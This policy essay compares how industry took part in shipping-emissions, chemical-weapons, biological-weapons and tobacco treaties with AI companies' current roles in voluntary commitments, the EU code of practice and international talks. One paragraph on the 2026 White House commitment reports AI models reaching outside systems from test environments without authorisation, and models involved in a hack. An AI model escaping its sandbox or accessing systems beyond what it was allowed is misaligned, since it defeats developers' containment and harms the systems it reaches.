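Secretary-General Arsenio Dominguez said that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could complicate its implementation. Gao (2026), in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, reports that negotiators will work on a new text in April 2027, and that the rules would take effect in 2029 and the first compliance period would begin in 2030. The outline for that text starts with a single target, whose level is undecided. It would also let companies meet their obligations by investing in cleaner shipping and keep the returns, so a shipowner could profit from missing the target.

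### The industry's position on the framework

Shipping companies did not lead the opposition. The ICS and the World Shipping Council, which represents container lines, had backed the framework as it stood before the October 2025 vote, according to *Shipping Industry Presses for Global IMO Climate Deal* (Schuler, 2026). In a joint statement on 18 November 2026, they and seven other trade associations asked governments to agree on global rules but did not endorse the framework. They acknowledged that governments were still considering other proposals.

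The associations' support for one global rule is credible because ships trade worldwide, and owners who have ordered vessels for new fuels need to know whether cleaner fuel will be profitable. But they could also support a very weak global rule. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Must Provide Global Net-Zero Framework, Say Industry Trade Groups* (2026) quotes them asking for a framework that "reflects cost and availability" of fuels, wording that both sides of the dispute could accept.

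The associations may have dropped their endorsement because they saw that the framework could not pass, or because delay might bring a cheaper alternative. The public record doesn't show which. Either way, governments that opposed the framework no longer faced an industry that explicitly supported it.

After the talks failed, the ICS said that an IMO measure must replace unilateral carbon prices, as Ship & Bunker's *ICS Expresses Disappointment Over Lack of Deal on Net-Zero Framework* (2026) reports. The EU has charged ships for emissions on voyages to and from its ports since 2024. Charging ships twice for the same tonne would be hard to defend, but if the IMO's price were lower than the EU's, replacing the EU's would cut what many ships already pay.

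## Industry helping to design a treaty and industry kept out: chemical weapons, biological weapons and tobacco

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an international agency sends its own inspectors to chemical plants, so unlike shipowners, chemical companies cannot choose who inspects them. But the companies helped write the rules for those inspections. Governments later tried and failed to agree on a similar system for biological weapons with the drug industry, which was much warier than the chemical industry had been. The tobacco treaty instead requires governments to keep tobacco companies away from policy.

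### Why chemical companies supported a ban

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans making, holding and using chemical weapons. It took effect in 1997 and has 193 member states. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, checks compliance. It has to inspect civilian factories because many ingredients of chemical weapons also have ordinary uses. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for the US Congress, gives the example of thiodiglycol, a solvent in ballpoint ink that can be turned into mustard agent in one step.

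Some American chemical companies had made poison gas in the First World War, and they lobbied successfully against Senate approval of the 1925 ban on its use. By 1978 their trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, supported a complete ban. Its members no longer made chemical weapons, so they had no sales to lose. They also expected better terms if they joined the talks, and after the public anger over napalm and Agent Orange in Vietnam they did not want to be seen opposing a ban. Apart from reporting and inspections, the ban would require nothing new of them.

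### The Canberra conference

In September 1989 the Australian government brought negotiators and chemical companies together in Canberra. About 400 delegates came from more than 60 countries, and the companies present accounted for some 95% of the world's chemical production. In his *Speech at Opening Dinner Government/Industry Conference Against Chemical Weapons*, Australian Prime Minister Hawke (1989) told the delegates that honest traders were more likely to come under suspicion without a treaty. The companies had reason to worry, since investigators had linked European companies to Libya's chemical weapons programme.

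Chemical companies promised to work with governments towards a global ban on chemical weapons. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms*, the major producers had previously disagreed about inspections, and the last obstacle to a joint statement was developing countries' fear that a ban would hold back their economies. An industry group then met regularly with the negotiators in Geneva.

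The industry group got several provisions that limited how much inspectors could see, but in June 1991 it also asked for inspections to cover far more plants. The draft treaty concentrated on factories, mostly in Western countries, that handled known weapons ingredients. The group proposed random inspections of any plant in the world capable of making such chemicals. This would have spread the burden to Western companies' competitors and made it riskier for a government to use an ordinary factory to make weapons.

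The negotiators widened the system, but by less than the industry had asked, because some governments wanted a narrower rule. The US government had at first liked the idea of a wider system, then worried that it would expose secret military sites. Some developing countries wanted to protect their young chemical industries.

### Trial inspections and managed access

Governments tested the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspection procedures at working plants before they finished negotiating the treaty. The Office of Technology Assessment counted more than 200 national trial inspections. *Procedures Tested for a Chemical Arms Ban* (Lewis, 1989) reported that the United States, the Soviet Union, Sweden, Hungary, Italy and Brazil had all recently held trial inspections, partly to get private companies used to being inspected.

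The first American trial inspection took place in February 1989 at an Akzo plant in West Virginia that made a chemical that can be converted into nerve agent. The company put the cost at $10,000, or 100 hours of work. Industry representatives doubted that figure because a real inspection would involve foreign inspectors and different procedures. The Defense Department thought a large site with military secrets might have to spend $200,000 to $500,000. The Office of Technology Assessment considered this estimate high because some expenses would occur only once and companies would get better at preparing.

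In September 1990, a trial at a Monsanto herbicide plant in Louisiana tested managed access, under which the host controls what inspectors see but must satisfy them that the site is complying. Staff may cover a machine, log off a computer or clear papers from an office. They may let inspectors pick one building or filing cabinet at random instead of opening them all. If a process uses a secret catalyst, the company can provide samples of the raw material and the finished product but withhold the mixture in between.

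Covering equipment doesn't protect all sensitive information. Kathleen Bailey of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory told the Senate in 1997 that, in a mock inspection of a rocket propellant plant, samples taken outside the building had revealed classified details of the propellant and how it was made. A Commerce Department official replied that government escorts would control how inspectors used their instruments. That may work for the inspectors' own equipment, but Bailey was concerned that someone could take a sample secretly.

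### One plant inspection

This example follows the UK government's guide for companies, *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016). Suppose an ink factory uses 40 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year. That is above the 10-tonne threshold for that class of chemical, so the factory is open to inspection.

1. The OPCW gives at least 48 hours' notice. Usually two to four inspectors fly in, and British officials check their passports, instruments and written instructions at the airport.
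2. At the factory, a manager has up to three hours to explain the site, its products and its safety rules. The inspectors then agree a plan with the company and the government escorts, after a tour if they want one.
3. The inspectors walk through the production area, control room, stores, laboratories and waste plant. They may also ask to see the first-aid room and fire station, presumably because unusual medicines or protective gear could give away secret work. They don't operate any equipment themselves.
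4. They compare the company's declaration with its purchase, production, sales and waste records for the past three years.
5. Within 24 hours of finishing, they write a preliminary report. The company can point out errors and trade secrets before the inspectors and the government sign it.

The visit can last up to 96 hours, not counting the time for the report. Much of the work in step 4 is a calculation called a mass balance:

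opening stock + purchases = use + sales + waste + closing stock.

If the factory began a year with 5 tonnes and bought 41 more, it has to account for 46 tonnes. It could do so with records showing that 40 tonnes went into ink, 1 ended up in waste and 5 were still in the store. If the ink sold that year could have contained only 32 tonnes, the inspectors would want to know what happened to the other 8.

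Managed access still allows this check, because inspectors can find out where a chemical went without learning the recipe for the ink. The UK government warns companies to use managed access sparingly, since a plant that hides too much looks guilty. If a company withholds so much that the inspectors can't complete their check, the inspectors record an "uncertainty", which casts doubt on the whole country's compliance. In Britain the company could also face prosecution.

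### What 200 inspections a year can find

The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year from 2015 to 2019. The number fell to about 80 during the pandemic and had recovered only to 200 by 2024 (OPCW 2025). Member states set the annual number of inspections when they approve the budget.

| Type of site | Open to inspection | Inspected in 2024 | Average gap at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 (weapons agents and their closest ingredients) | 28 | 11 | 2.5 years |
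| Schedule 2 (weapons ingredients with limited commercial use) | 229 | 42 | 5.5 years |
| Schedule 3 (weapons ingredients with large commercial use) | 374 | 10 | 37 years |
| Other organic chemical plants | 4,441 | 137 | 32 years |

The last row contains most of the ordinary plants that the industry had wanted to include in 1991. A visit about once every 32 years is a weak deterrent, although plant operators can't predict when it will happen.

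The inspectors recorded no uncertainties in 2024. Eleven visits raised issues that needed further attention, and after 108 visits the inspectors asked for more information in the site's declaration. They took samples on only six visits. Trade records were much worse. Of 807 declared transfers of controlled chemicals above the reporting threshold, 567 had discrepancies. Most of these may be clerical, but a diverted shipment would be hard to spot among so many.

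A clean record at declared plants is also weak evidence about undeclared ones. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and has since amended its first declaration 20 times, adding a weapons factory and four research sites, among other things. At the end of 2024, 19 of the 26 problems the OPCW had raised with Syria were still unresolved. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, declared or not, but no state had ever demanded one when the UK guide was published, and none did in 2024. Chemical companies can't fix this, because only governments can decide to accuse another country.

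The chemical industry's international association, ICCA, has objected that some of the OPCW's work on chemical safety has no clear link to the convention and could imply that the industry is unsafe.

### The American vote on the chemical treaty

Companies probably had their greatest influence on the convention during ratification. Trapp, a former OPCW official, writes in *Civil Society, Chemical Industry and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2012) that support from industry and civil society was critical to many countries' decisions to join.

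In the United States, the treaty's opponents claimed to speak for business. At a hearing on 15 April 1997, Jesse Helms, chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, said the Chemical Manufacturers Association had only 191 members, while the treaty would affect at least 3,000 businesses (recorded in the committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, 1997). He quoted Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary, who had argued that large companies cope easily with regulation, which keeps smaller rivals out. Stigler had made much the same argument about regulation in general.

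The association's president, Fred Webber, answered with a letter of support that his board had signed the day before. He said that a third of his members had sales below $100 million, and that only about 200 American facilities would face both reporting and inspection. The Commerce Department expected about 2,000 sites to file reports, more than 90% of them on a three-page form. FAS's *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective* reports that a second association, made up mostly of small chemical companies, also favoured ratification. But a vice-president of Dixie Chemical testified that he feared for his company's trade secrets.

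The companies also had a commercial reason to want ratification, because the convention restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that have not joined, much as the ozone treaty does. Webber told senators in another letter, quoted in FAS's *Business backs the CWC*, that the industry stood to lose "hundreds of millions in overseas sales" if the United States did not join.

The Senate approved the treaty on 24 April by 74 votes to 26, seven more than it needed. Nobody can say how many senators the companies persuaded, but their support made it much harder to argue that the treaty would ruin their business. The Senate also barred inspectors from sending samples to laboratories outside the United States, which weakened a right the treaty gives them. Because of this restriction, it is hard to blame companies alone for the inspection system's limits.

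### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but does not provide for inspections. Its members began negotiating a supplementary protocol in 1995. Under the chairman's draft of 2001, governments would have declared their most relevant laboratories and factories. Inspectors would have visited some of these at random and could have investigated suspected violations.

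On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft biological weapons protocol, and the talks collapsed. His main reasons, given in USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), were that the protocol would not help the United States verify compliance and would endanger national security and confidential business information.

#### The drug industry's objections

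Drug companies feared losing trade secrets, and they had more to lose than chemical companies. A firm may spend years developing one strain of microbe, and a visitor who left with a few living cells could grow the whole product. A badly handled visit to a Pfizer site in 1994, arranged by the State Department, made the industry even warier.

Yet the main American drug and biotechnology associations had supported the chemical treaty, so they were not against inspections in principle. A joint paper by the Federation of American Scientists and PhRMA, the drug companies' association, discussed rules similar to the chemical treaty's managed access, under which inspectors and the host country would negotiate access. The host could take whatever steps it thought necessary to protect secrets, but would have to make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' questions in some other way.

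Such rules probably weakened the protocol, which made it easier for the US government to say that inspections would not catch cheats. To that extent, the drug industry contributed to the failure.

#### The government's own reasons

Mahley denied that lobbying by drug companies explained the decision, according to a second USINFO report (2001). An official would probably deny this whether or not it was true, so his other objections are better evidence. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, reported that he criticised some countries' demands to abolish existing export controls, as well as limits he considered too strict on investigating disease outbreaks. Neither objection had much to do with trade secrets. The Defense Department and the CIA also had their own concerns about inspections.

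The United States said that nobody could fix the draft, and it rejected any legally binding protocol. This also suggests that industry was not the main cause of the rejection, because a government acting for drug companies could have demanded better protection for their secrets instead.

*The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) called the American decision "a huge mistake based on illogical assessments". But *The BWC Protocol* (Ward, 2004) argues that the talks would have reached an impasse even without the American statement, because some states had wanted all along to weaken the convention.

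#### The technical problem

Cheating is much harder to detect with biological weapons than with chemical ones. A mass balance works for thiodiglycol because a factory can't make 8 tonnes of it from a few grams. Microbes multiply, so someone could start with a single vial, grow a dangerous quantity, and destroy or remove it before inspectors arrived. The tanks that grow bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon. Some of the germs that could be used in weapons also occur naturally in soil or animals, so finding one may not prove anything.

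Managed access therefore weakens inspections more in biology than in chemistry. Inspectors who can't see part of a chemical plant can still check whether the quantities add up. In a biological plant they would depend much more on looking around, interviewing staff and testing samples, and testing is the greatest threat to a company's secrets. According to Dando and Whitby (2024), Mahley said in 2010 that the chemical treaty had been an "albatross" for the biological weapons negotiations because so many people took it as a model.

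This difficulty explains more of the failure than lobbying does, although it doesn't show that the protocol was worthless. Visits might have deterred some cheating or revealed odd behaviour that justified a closer look. Experts could have tested this with more trial inspections. CSIS (2004), a Washington research institute, brought together more than a dozen senior industry scientists and managers to plan such trials, but only after the talks had failed.

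### Keeping the tobacco industry out

WHO's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, which governments adopted in 2003, covers measures such as taxes, advertising bans and smoke-free public places. Its Article 5.3 requires governments to protect their tobacco policies "from commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". The negotiators had good reason to be suspicious of the tobacco companies, because a WHO inquiry in 2000 had used the companies' own documents to show that they had secretly worked to undermine WHO's tobacco programme.

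Guidelines that the members adopted in 2008 explain how to apply the article. Their premise, as summarised in the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *How to Protect Public Policy from the Tobacco Industry*, is a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the industry's interests and public health. Under the guidelines, officials should meet tobacco companies only when regulation requires it, and do so openly. Governments should refuse partnerships with the industry, avoid conflicts of interest and give it no special favours. On the ozone panel, by contrast, experts from affected companies may serve if they disclose their interests.

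Officials can still hear from the industry under these rules, for example when they need facts about its products. The text also only encourages governments to follow the guidelines "to the extent possible in accordance with their national law" (WHO, 2009).

#### How well governments apply the guidelines

Some governments have gone quite far in limiting contact with the tobacco industry. In 2010, the Philippines restricted it for all civil servants. The *Handbook on the Implementation of WHO FCTC Article 5.3* (Sy, 2025) collects such policies from many countries. It comes from a group that campaigns for Article 5.3, and because it is a collection of good examples, it doesn't show how common such policies are.

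*Controlling corporate influence in health policy making*, by Fooks, Smith and colleagues, assessed more systematically which recommendations governments had put into effect and how strongly. It found that implementation was incomplete and uneven. A health ministry may refuse to meet a cigarette company while the finance or trade ministry still meets it, and taxes and trade rules affect smoking as much as health campaigns do.

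Excluding the industry is hardest where the government owns it. The guidelines cover state-owned companies too, but in China the same state body regulates tobacco and runs the national cigarette company. China consumed over 2.5 million tonnes of cigarettes in 2013, more than the next 40 countries combined, according to York University's *Global tobacco control treaty is leaving some countries vulnerable* (2019).

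#### Whether the treaty reduced smoking

*Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues, 2019) tested whether the whole treaty affected cigarette consumption. It used figures for 1970 to 2015 from 71 countries with about 85% of the world's population. One method compared the trend in cigarettes per adult before 2003 with the trend afterwards. The other used the pre-2003 figures to forecast consumption without the treaty and compared that forecast with actual consumption.

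Global cigarette consumption per adult was already falling before 2003, and neither method found a significant change in how fast it fell after that. But adults in rich countries smoked over 1,000 fewer cigarettes a year than forecast, while adults in low- and middle-income countries smoked over 500 more than forecast.

Hoffman suggested to Medical Xpress (2019) that one explanation was that tobacco companies had turned to countries that were adopting controls more slowly. If so, the treaty could have accidentally done some harm. The split is consistent with this, but rising incomes in Asia could also have increased smoking there, and the study did not track what the companies did.

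The result weakens the claim that the treaty had a large, rapid effect worldwide. It doesn't show that tobacco taxes or smoking bans fail, because many governments had them before 2003 and others adopted them years later. The researchers also couldn't compare members with a similar group of non-members, because almost every country joined. In a published reply, *Do more to end smoking among the 1.3 billion tobacco users* (2019), other researchers agreed with the study's overall conclusions but said it had not stressed the long-term value of treaties.

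The study provides even less evidence about the effect of keeping the industry out, because the guidelines appeared five years after the date it tested and many governments have hardly applied them. A better test would compare countries that adopted strict limits on contact with otherwise similar countries that did not. Even that comparison could mislead, since a government willing to shut out cigarette companies would probably also be more willing to tax them.

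### What differed besides the industry's role

| | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | Tobacco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry's role | Helped to design and test inspections | Consulted, with strong reservations | Governments told to limit contact |
| Effect of the treaty's goal on sales | Almost none | Almost none | Fewer customers |
| Cost of inspection to a company | Staff time and some risk to secrets | Possible loss of the product itself | None, as the treaty has no such inspections |
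| Can outsiders check compliance? | Partly, by accounting for quantities | Very hard | Yes, from laws, taxes and sales |

Governments worked with chemical companies that had already accepted the ban, and shut out tobacco companies that had spent decades resisting controls. Because of this difference, the cases don't show that treaties work better when industry helps to write them. Nor do the tobacco treaty's modest results show that excluding cigarette makers was a mistake, since the treaty might have been much weaker if they had helped to draft it.

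Having a seat probably matters less than whether a company can keep its business while meeting the treaty's goal. Chemical companies can still sell solvents when mustard gas is banned, and DuPont could sell new refrigerants after it gave up CFCs. Cigarette companies had no safe cigarette to sell instead. Some now argue that vaping and heated tobacco have changed this and that governments should work with them again, but their argument is less convincing because they still promote cigarettes.

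Drug companies are the more useful comparison for the chemical industry, because neither depended on selling weapons. The two industries differed in what an inspector could take away and in how much an inspection could prove. The chemical industry's help was valuable because a workable check was possible, and more than 200 trials had shown negotiators how to carry it out without exposing every secret. Inspections of data centres raise the same question of how to protect secrets, because an AI model's weights, like a strain of microbe, could be worth stealing whole.

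## The seats AI companies hold today

AI companies have made voluntary promises, commented on draft rules and attended summits. Chemical companies had a far larger role at Geneva, where they helped design inspections. Of the arrangements below, only the European code of practice is backed by a law.

| Kind of seat | Who holds it | What companies promised | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
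| Voluntary signatory, Seoul (2024) | 20 companies | To publish safety frameworks and stop if risks exceed their own limits | Public criticism |
| Voluntary signatory, White House (2026) | Six American companies | Internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | Public criticism |
| Consulted on a legal code, then signatory, European Union (2025) | Most large Western developers, but not Meta | To follow set practices on transparency, copyright and safety | Fines under the AI Act |
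| Guest at a summit, Evian (2026) | Heads of leading developers | Nothing | Nothing |
| Stakeholder, UN Global Dialogue | Companies and trade bodies | Nothing | Nothing |
| None reported, US–China dialogue | Governments only | Nothing | Nothing |

### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The 20 include the main American developers, Mistral in France, Samsung and Naver in South Korea, and Zhipu and MiniMax in China.

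Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds, the levels of severe risk that the company would consider intolerable without adequate safeguards. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds. That is a strong promise, but each company chooses its own thresholds and judges whether its models have crossed them.

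By March 2025, METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models, had found published policies from 12 of the 20 companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the Seoul summit, so those policies did not result from the commitments. But several others, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, published theirs in the days before the Paris summit, and the deadline probably made them act sooner. The eight companies that missed it faced no consequences.

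The frameworks are weak. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored the 12 against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. Most frameworks gave no numerical limit on acceptable risk and did not specify which capabilities would make the company pause development. The companies had promised to set thresholds close to these. The study scored only documents, and a company may be more or less careful in practice than its framework suggests.

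Companies' actual conduct is harder to check. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published the accompanying safety information weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was honouring them. The commitments include transparency but set no deadline for publishing test results, so neither side could prove its case.

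Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI added that it might relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable ones. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause training whenever its safeguards fell short. It now promises a delay only in narrower circumstances, which include being ahead of its competitors. Both changes follow from the same problem. A company that stops alone loses business and may not make anyone safer. An agreement binding all the main developers would address this, but the Seoul commitments leave each company free to change its own limits.

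### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU. The code of practice explains how to meet those duties. Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but the law applies to them either way.

About 1,000 participants joined the drafting, which began in the autumn of 2024. They included companies, academics, civil society groups and national officials. Thirteen independent experts chaired the working groups and wrote the text, so companies had no vote on it, but they had better access to the chairs than most other participants. In *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025), the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl reported that model developers had their own workshops with the chairs, while others often had to submit written questions and vote on which ones the chairs should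 answer.

Consulting developers separately made sense because they would have to follow the code and knew the most about how to test their models. But the chairs could also have met separately with the critics.

The text got milder in places. Between the first and third drafts, large-scale discrimination moved from the list of risks developers must assess to a list they need only consider. Companies had asked for a shorter list, but the American government was also lobbying against the code, so it is hard to say who was responsible.

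The final version, published in July 2025, kept several requirements that developers disliked. For the most capable models, a company must write a safety framework and send the EU's AI Office a report before release. It must also get outside evaluators to test the model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched and found nobody qualified. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a major cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

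Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. Mistral signed even though its chief executive had just joined other European business leaders in asking for a two-year pause in the AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. No large Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

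Meta refused to sign the code but must still show by other means that it complies with the law. The European Commission has warned that companies outside the code may face more requests for information, while signatories get a clearer way to prove compliance. Because companies benefit from signing, the code is more like the influenza contracts than the Seoul commitments.

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models itself, and order companies to restrict or withdraw them. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

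### The lunch at Evian

On 17 June 2026, executives from several AI companies joined a working lunch with heads of government at the G7 summit in Evian, France. They included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Arthur Mensch of Mistral and Alexandr Wang of Meta. None of them had a formal role in the G7, but few industries get to meet with so many leaders at once.

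The companies used it to ask for common rules. Hassabis proposed a standards body led by the United States, working closely with other democracies, and Amodei urged the governments to "resist the temptation to splinter". Airlines and shipowners make the same request at ICAO and the IMO for similar commercial reasons. Altman differed slightly, telling the leaders not to cede their responsibilities to "AI labs like mine".

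Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) argues that governments should accept the proposal with two changes. Governments and civil society would have to take part in setting the standards, and the standards would have to be enforceable. Otherwise, the article warns, the companies would solve their own technical problems and governments would only appear to be doing something. The standards it has in mind go beyond safety, and include fair access to models and computing power for smaller companies. (Google and Meta are among the Brookings Institution's donors.)

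The article offers two precedents from finance. The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to set standards against money laundering, and countries that ignore them risk being blacklisted. The Basel Committee sets capital requirements for banks, which national regulators enforce. Central bank governors set up the committee in 1974. Brookings dates it to the aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis, but that was when the committee issued its third set of rules.

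These examples support the case for enforcement but give much less support to the companies' idea of sharing oversight, since the members of both bodies are governments, central banks and regulators. Banks lobby the Basel Committee hard, but they don't belong to it. The Evian proposal also concerned only democracies, so China, which has the main developers outside the United States, would not have helped write the standards.

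### The White House Joint Commitment

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a two-page document with President Trump called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The signatories were Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that companies should establish:

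1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also keep models from hacking into systems or using them in unintended ways.
2. A separate internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

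The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The document creates no legal duties, though it says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

#### The case for it

A voluntary agreement was available immediately, while Congress was deadlocked and Trump opposed new legislation. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball (2026) quotes Zuckerberg as calling the agreement "a start" and saying it would not be the last step. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls it a positive step in many ways but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

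The design is also sensible, though limited. A chief executive will find it harder to withhold information from a board committee that hears directly from the auditors. Boeing's handling of the 737 MAX test results shows why direct reporting matters.

#### The case against it

Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only strong legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Duball adds that nobody announced a way to enforce the commitments. When asked about misuse, Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with it. He did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers and might have been able to treat a broken public promise as deception.

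The companies' recent record of policing themselves is mixed. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached outside systems from test environments without authorisation, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents. The companies deserve credit for reporting these, but their controls had already failed. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before its models were involved in a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI now faces a class action over that hack, so ordinary law can still penalise a company that causes harm, with or without the commitment.

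Earlier promises to the White House are a fair guide to how the 2026 commitment might go. In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments, first from seven companies and eventually from 16. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored the companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights from theft, 11 of the 16 scored zero. Some of them may have had good security but not disclosed it, since a public description can help a thief. But outsiders can't assess measures they can't see, and they couldn't assess compliance with the 2026 commitment either unless the auditors' findings became public.

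All six signatories had already accepted the Seoul commitments. The new document is more specific than those commitments about auditors and boards, but it is weaker on the most important point, because none of its four layers requires a company to withhold a dangerous model. If each company hires its own auditor, the auditor will have the same conflict of interest as a classification society.

The commitment also depends on the people who made it. Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Nvidia may well keep his promise, but a contract would have made that more certain.

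### Industry at the United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments and other interested groups, first in Geneva in 2026 and then in New York in 2027. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who assess the evidence but may not prescribe policy.

#### What companies asked of the Global Dialogue

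Companies can take part in the Global Dialogue, but neither they nor governments vote, because the meeting ends in a summary by its chairs. CCIA, an American trade association whose members include Google, Amazon and Meta, asked in a written submission for industry to take part "on equal footing with governments". It wanted companies and other groups to help set the agenda and stay involved between meetings. It also asked the dialogue not to seek binding frameworks or negotiated outcomes.

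The General Assembly had already decided that the meeting would have no binding results, so the submission cannot have caused that decision. It does show that a large part of the industry wants a bigger role in a body with very little power. CCIA would include academics and civil society on the same terms as companies, but few of those groups could afford to send as many people to as many meetings.

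The association wants domestic AI rules to rest on voluntary international standards, especially those from a joint committee of the two main standards organisations, ISO and IEC. Countries vote in that committee through their national standards bodies, and many of the experts they send work for companies. The IMO has the same problem with company staff in national delegations, though in a less technical setting. Corporate Europe Observatory found in 2025 that more than half of the 143 members it could identify on Europe's own AI standards committee also worked for companies or consultancies. If governments made such standards compulsory, these experts would have written part of the law.

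#### Conflicts of interest on the scientific panel

The Secretary-General proposes the panel's members, and the General Assembly appoints them for three years. They serve as individuals. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the first 40 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. The founding resolution excludes UN employees but not company employees, and no more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, so two people from one developer could serve together. They could not control the findings of a 40-member panel, but they might be the only members who had seen how their company's newest models behaved.

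The resolution sets out no procedure like the ozone panel's for excluding a member from a topic. But the AI panel, unlike the ozone panel, has no treaty to advise on, so companies have less to gain from influencing it now than if governments began to negotiate limits.

### The US–China dialogue

Companies have had no reported role in the most important talks on AI between governments. On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in New York and proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks left out American export controls on chips. China's commerce ministry said that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI during this round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain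 close communication* (2026).

The presidents met in Washington days later. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports the White House's account that they agreed to a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. Nobody said which incidents were serious enough to report or what a report would contain. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that China confirmed both the channel and the November date.

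#### What came of the November round

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that a week before the presidents met again in Shenzhen, Bessent still planned to use the dialogue there to share methods of testing models and set up the alert channel.

The two governments' announcements after the meeting on 19 November were vaguer. Trump told NBC that they had agreed on the value of "at least minimum guardrails" but had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against safety risks and for AI to remain under human control.

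The most specific result came from Bessent, who said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That goes further than a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Xinhua did not mention military decisions, and neither side has explained how it would check the other's compliance.

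Neither government's account of the Shenzhen meeting included a formal session of the dialogue or the opening of the channel, though either could have happened in private. The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

#### Why the channel needs companies

China's foreign ministry calls its dialogue with the U.S. "inter-governmental" in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Keeping companies out prevents them from weakening an agreement during negotiations and keeps their trade secrets away from competitors in the other country.

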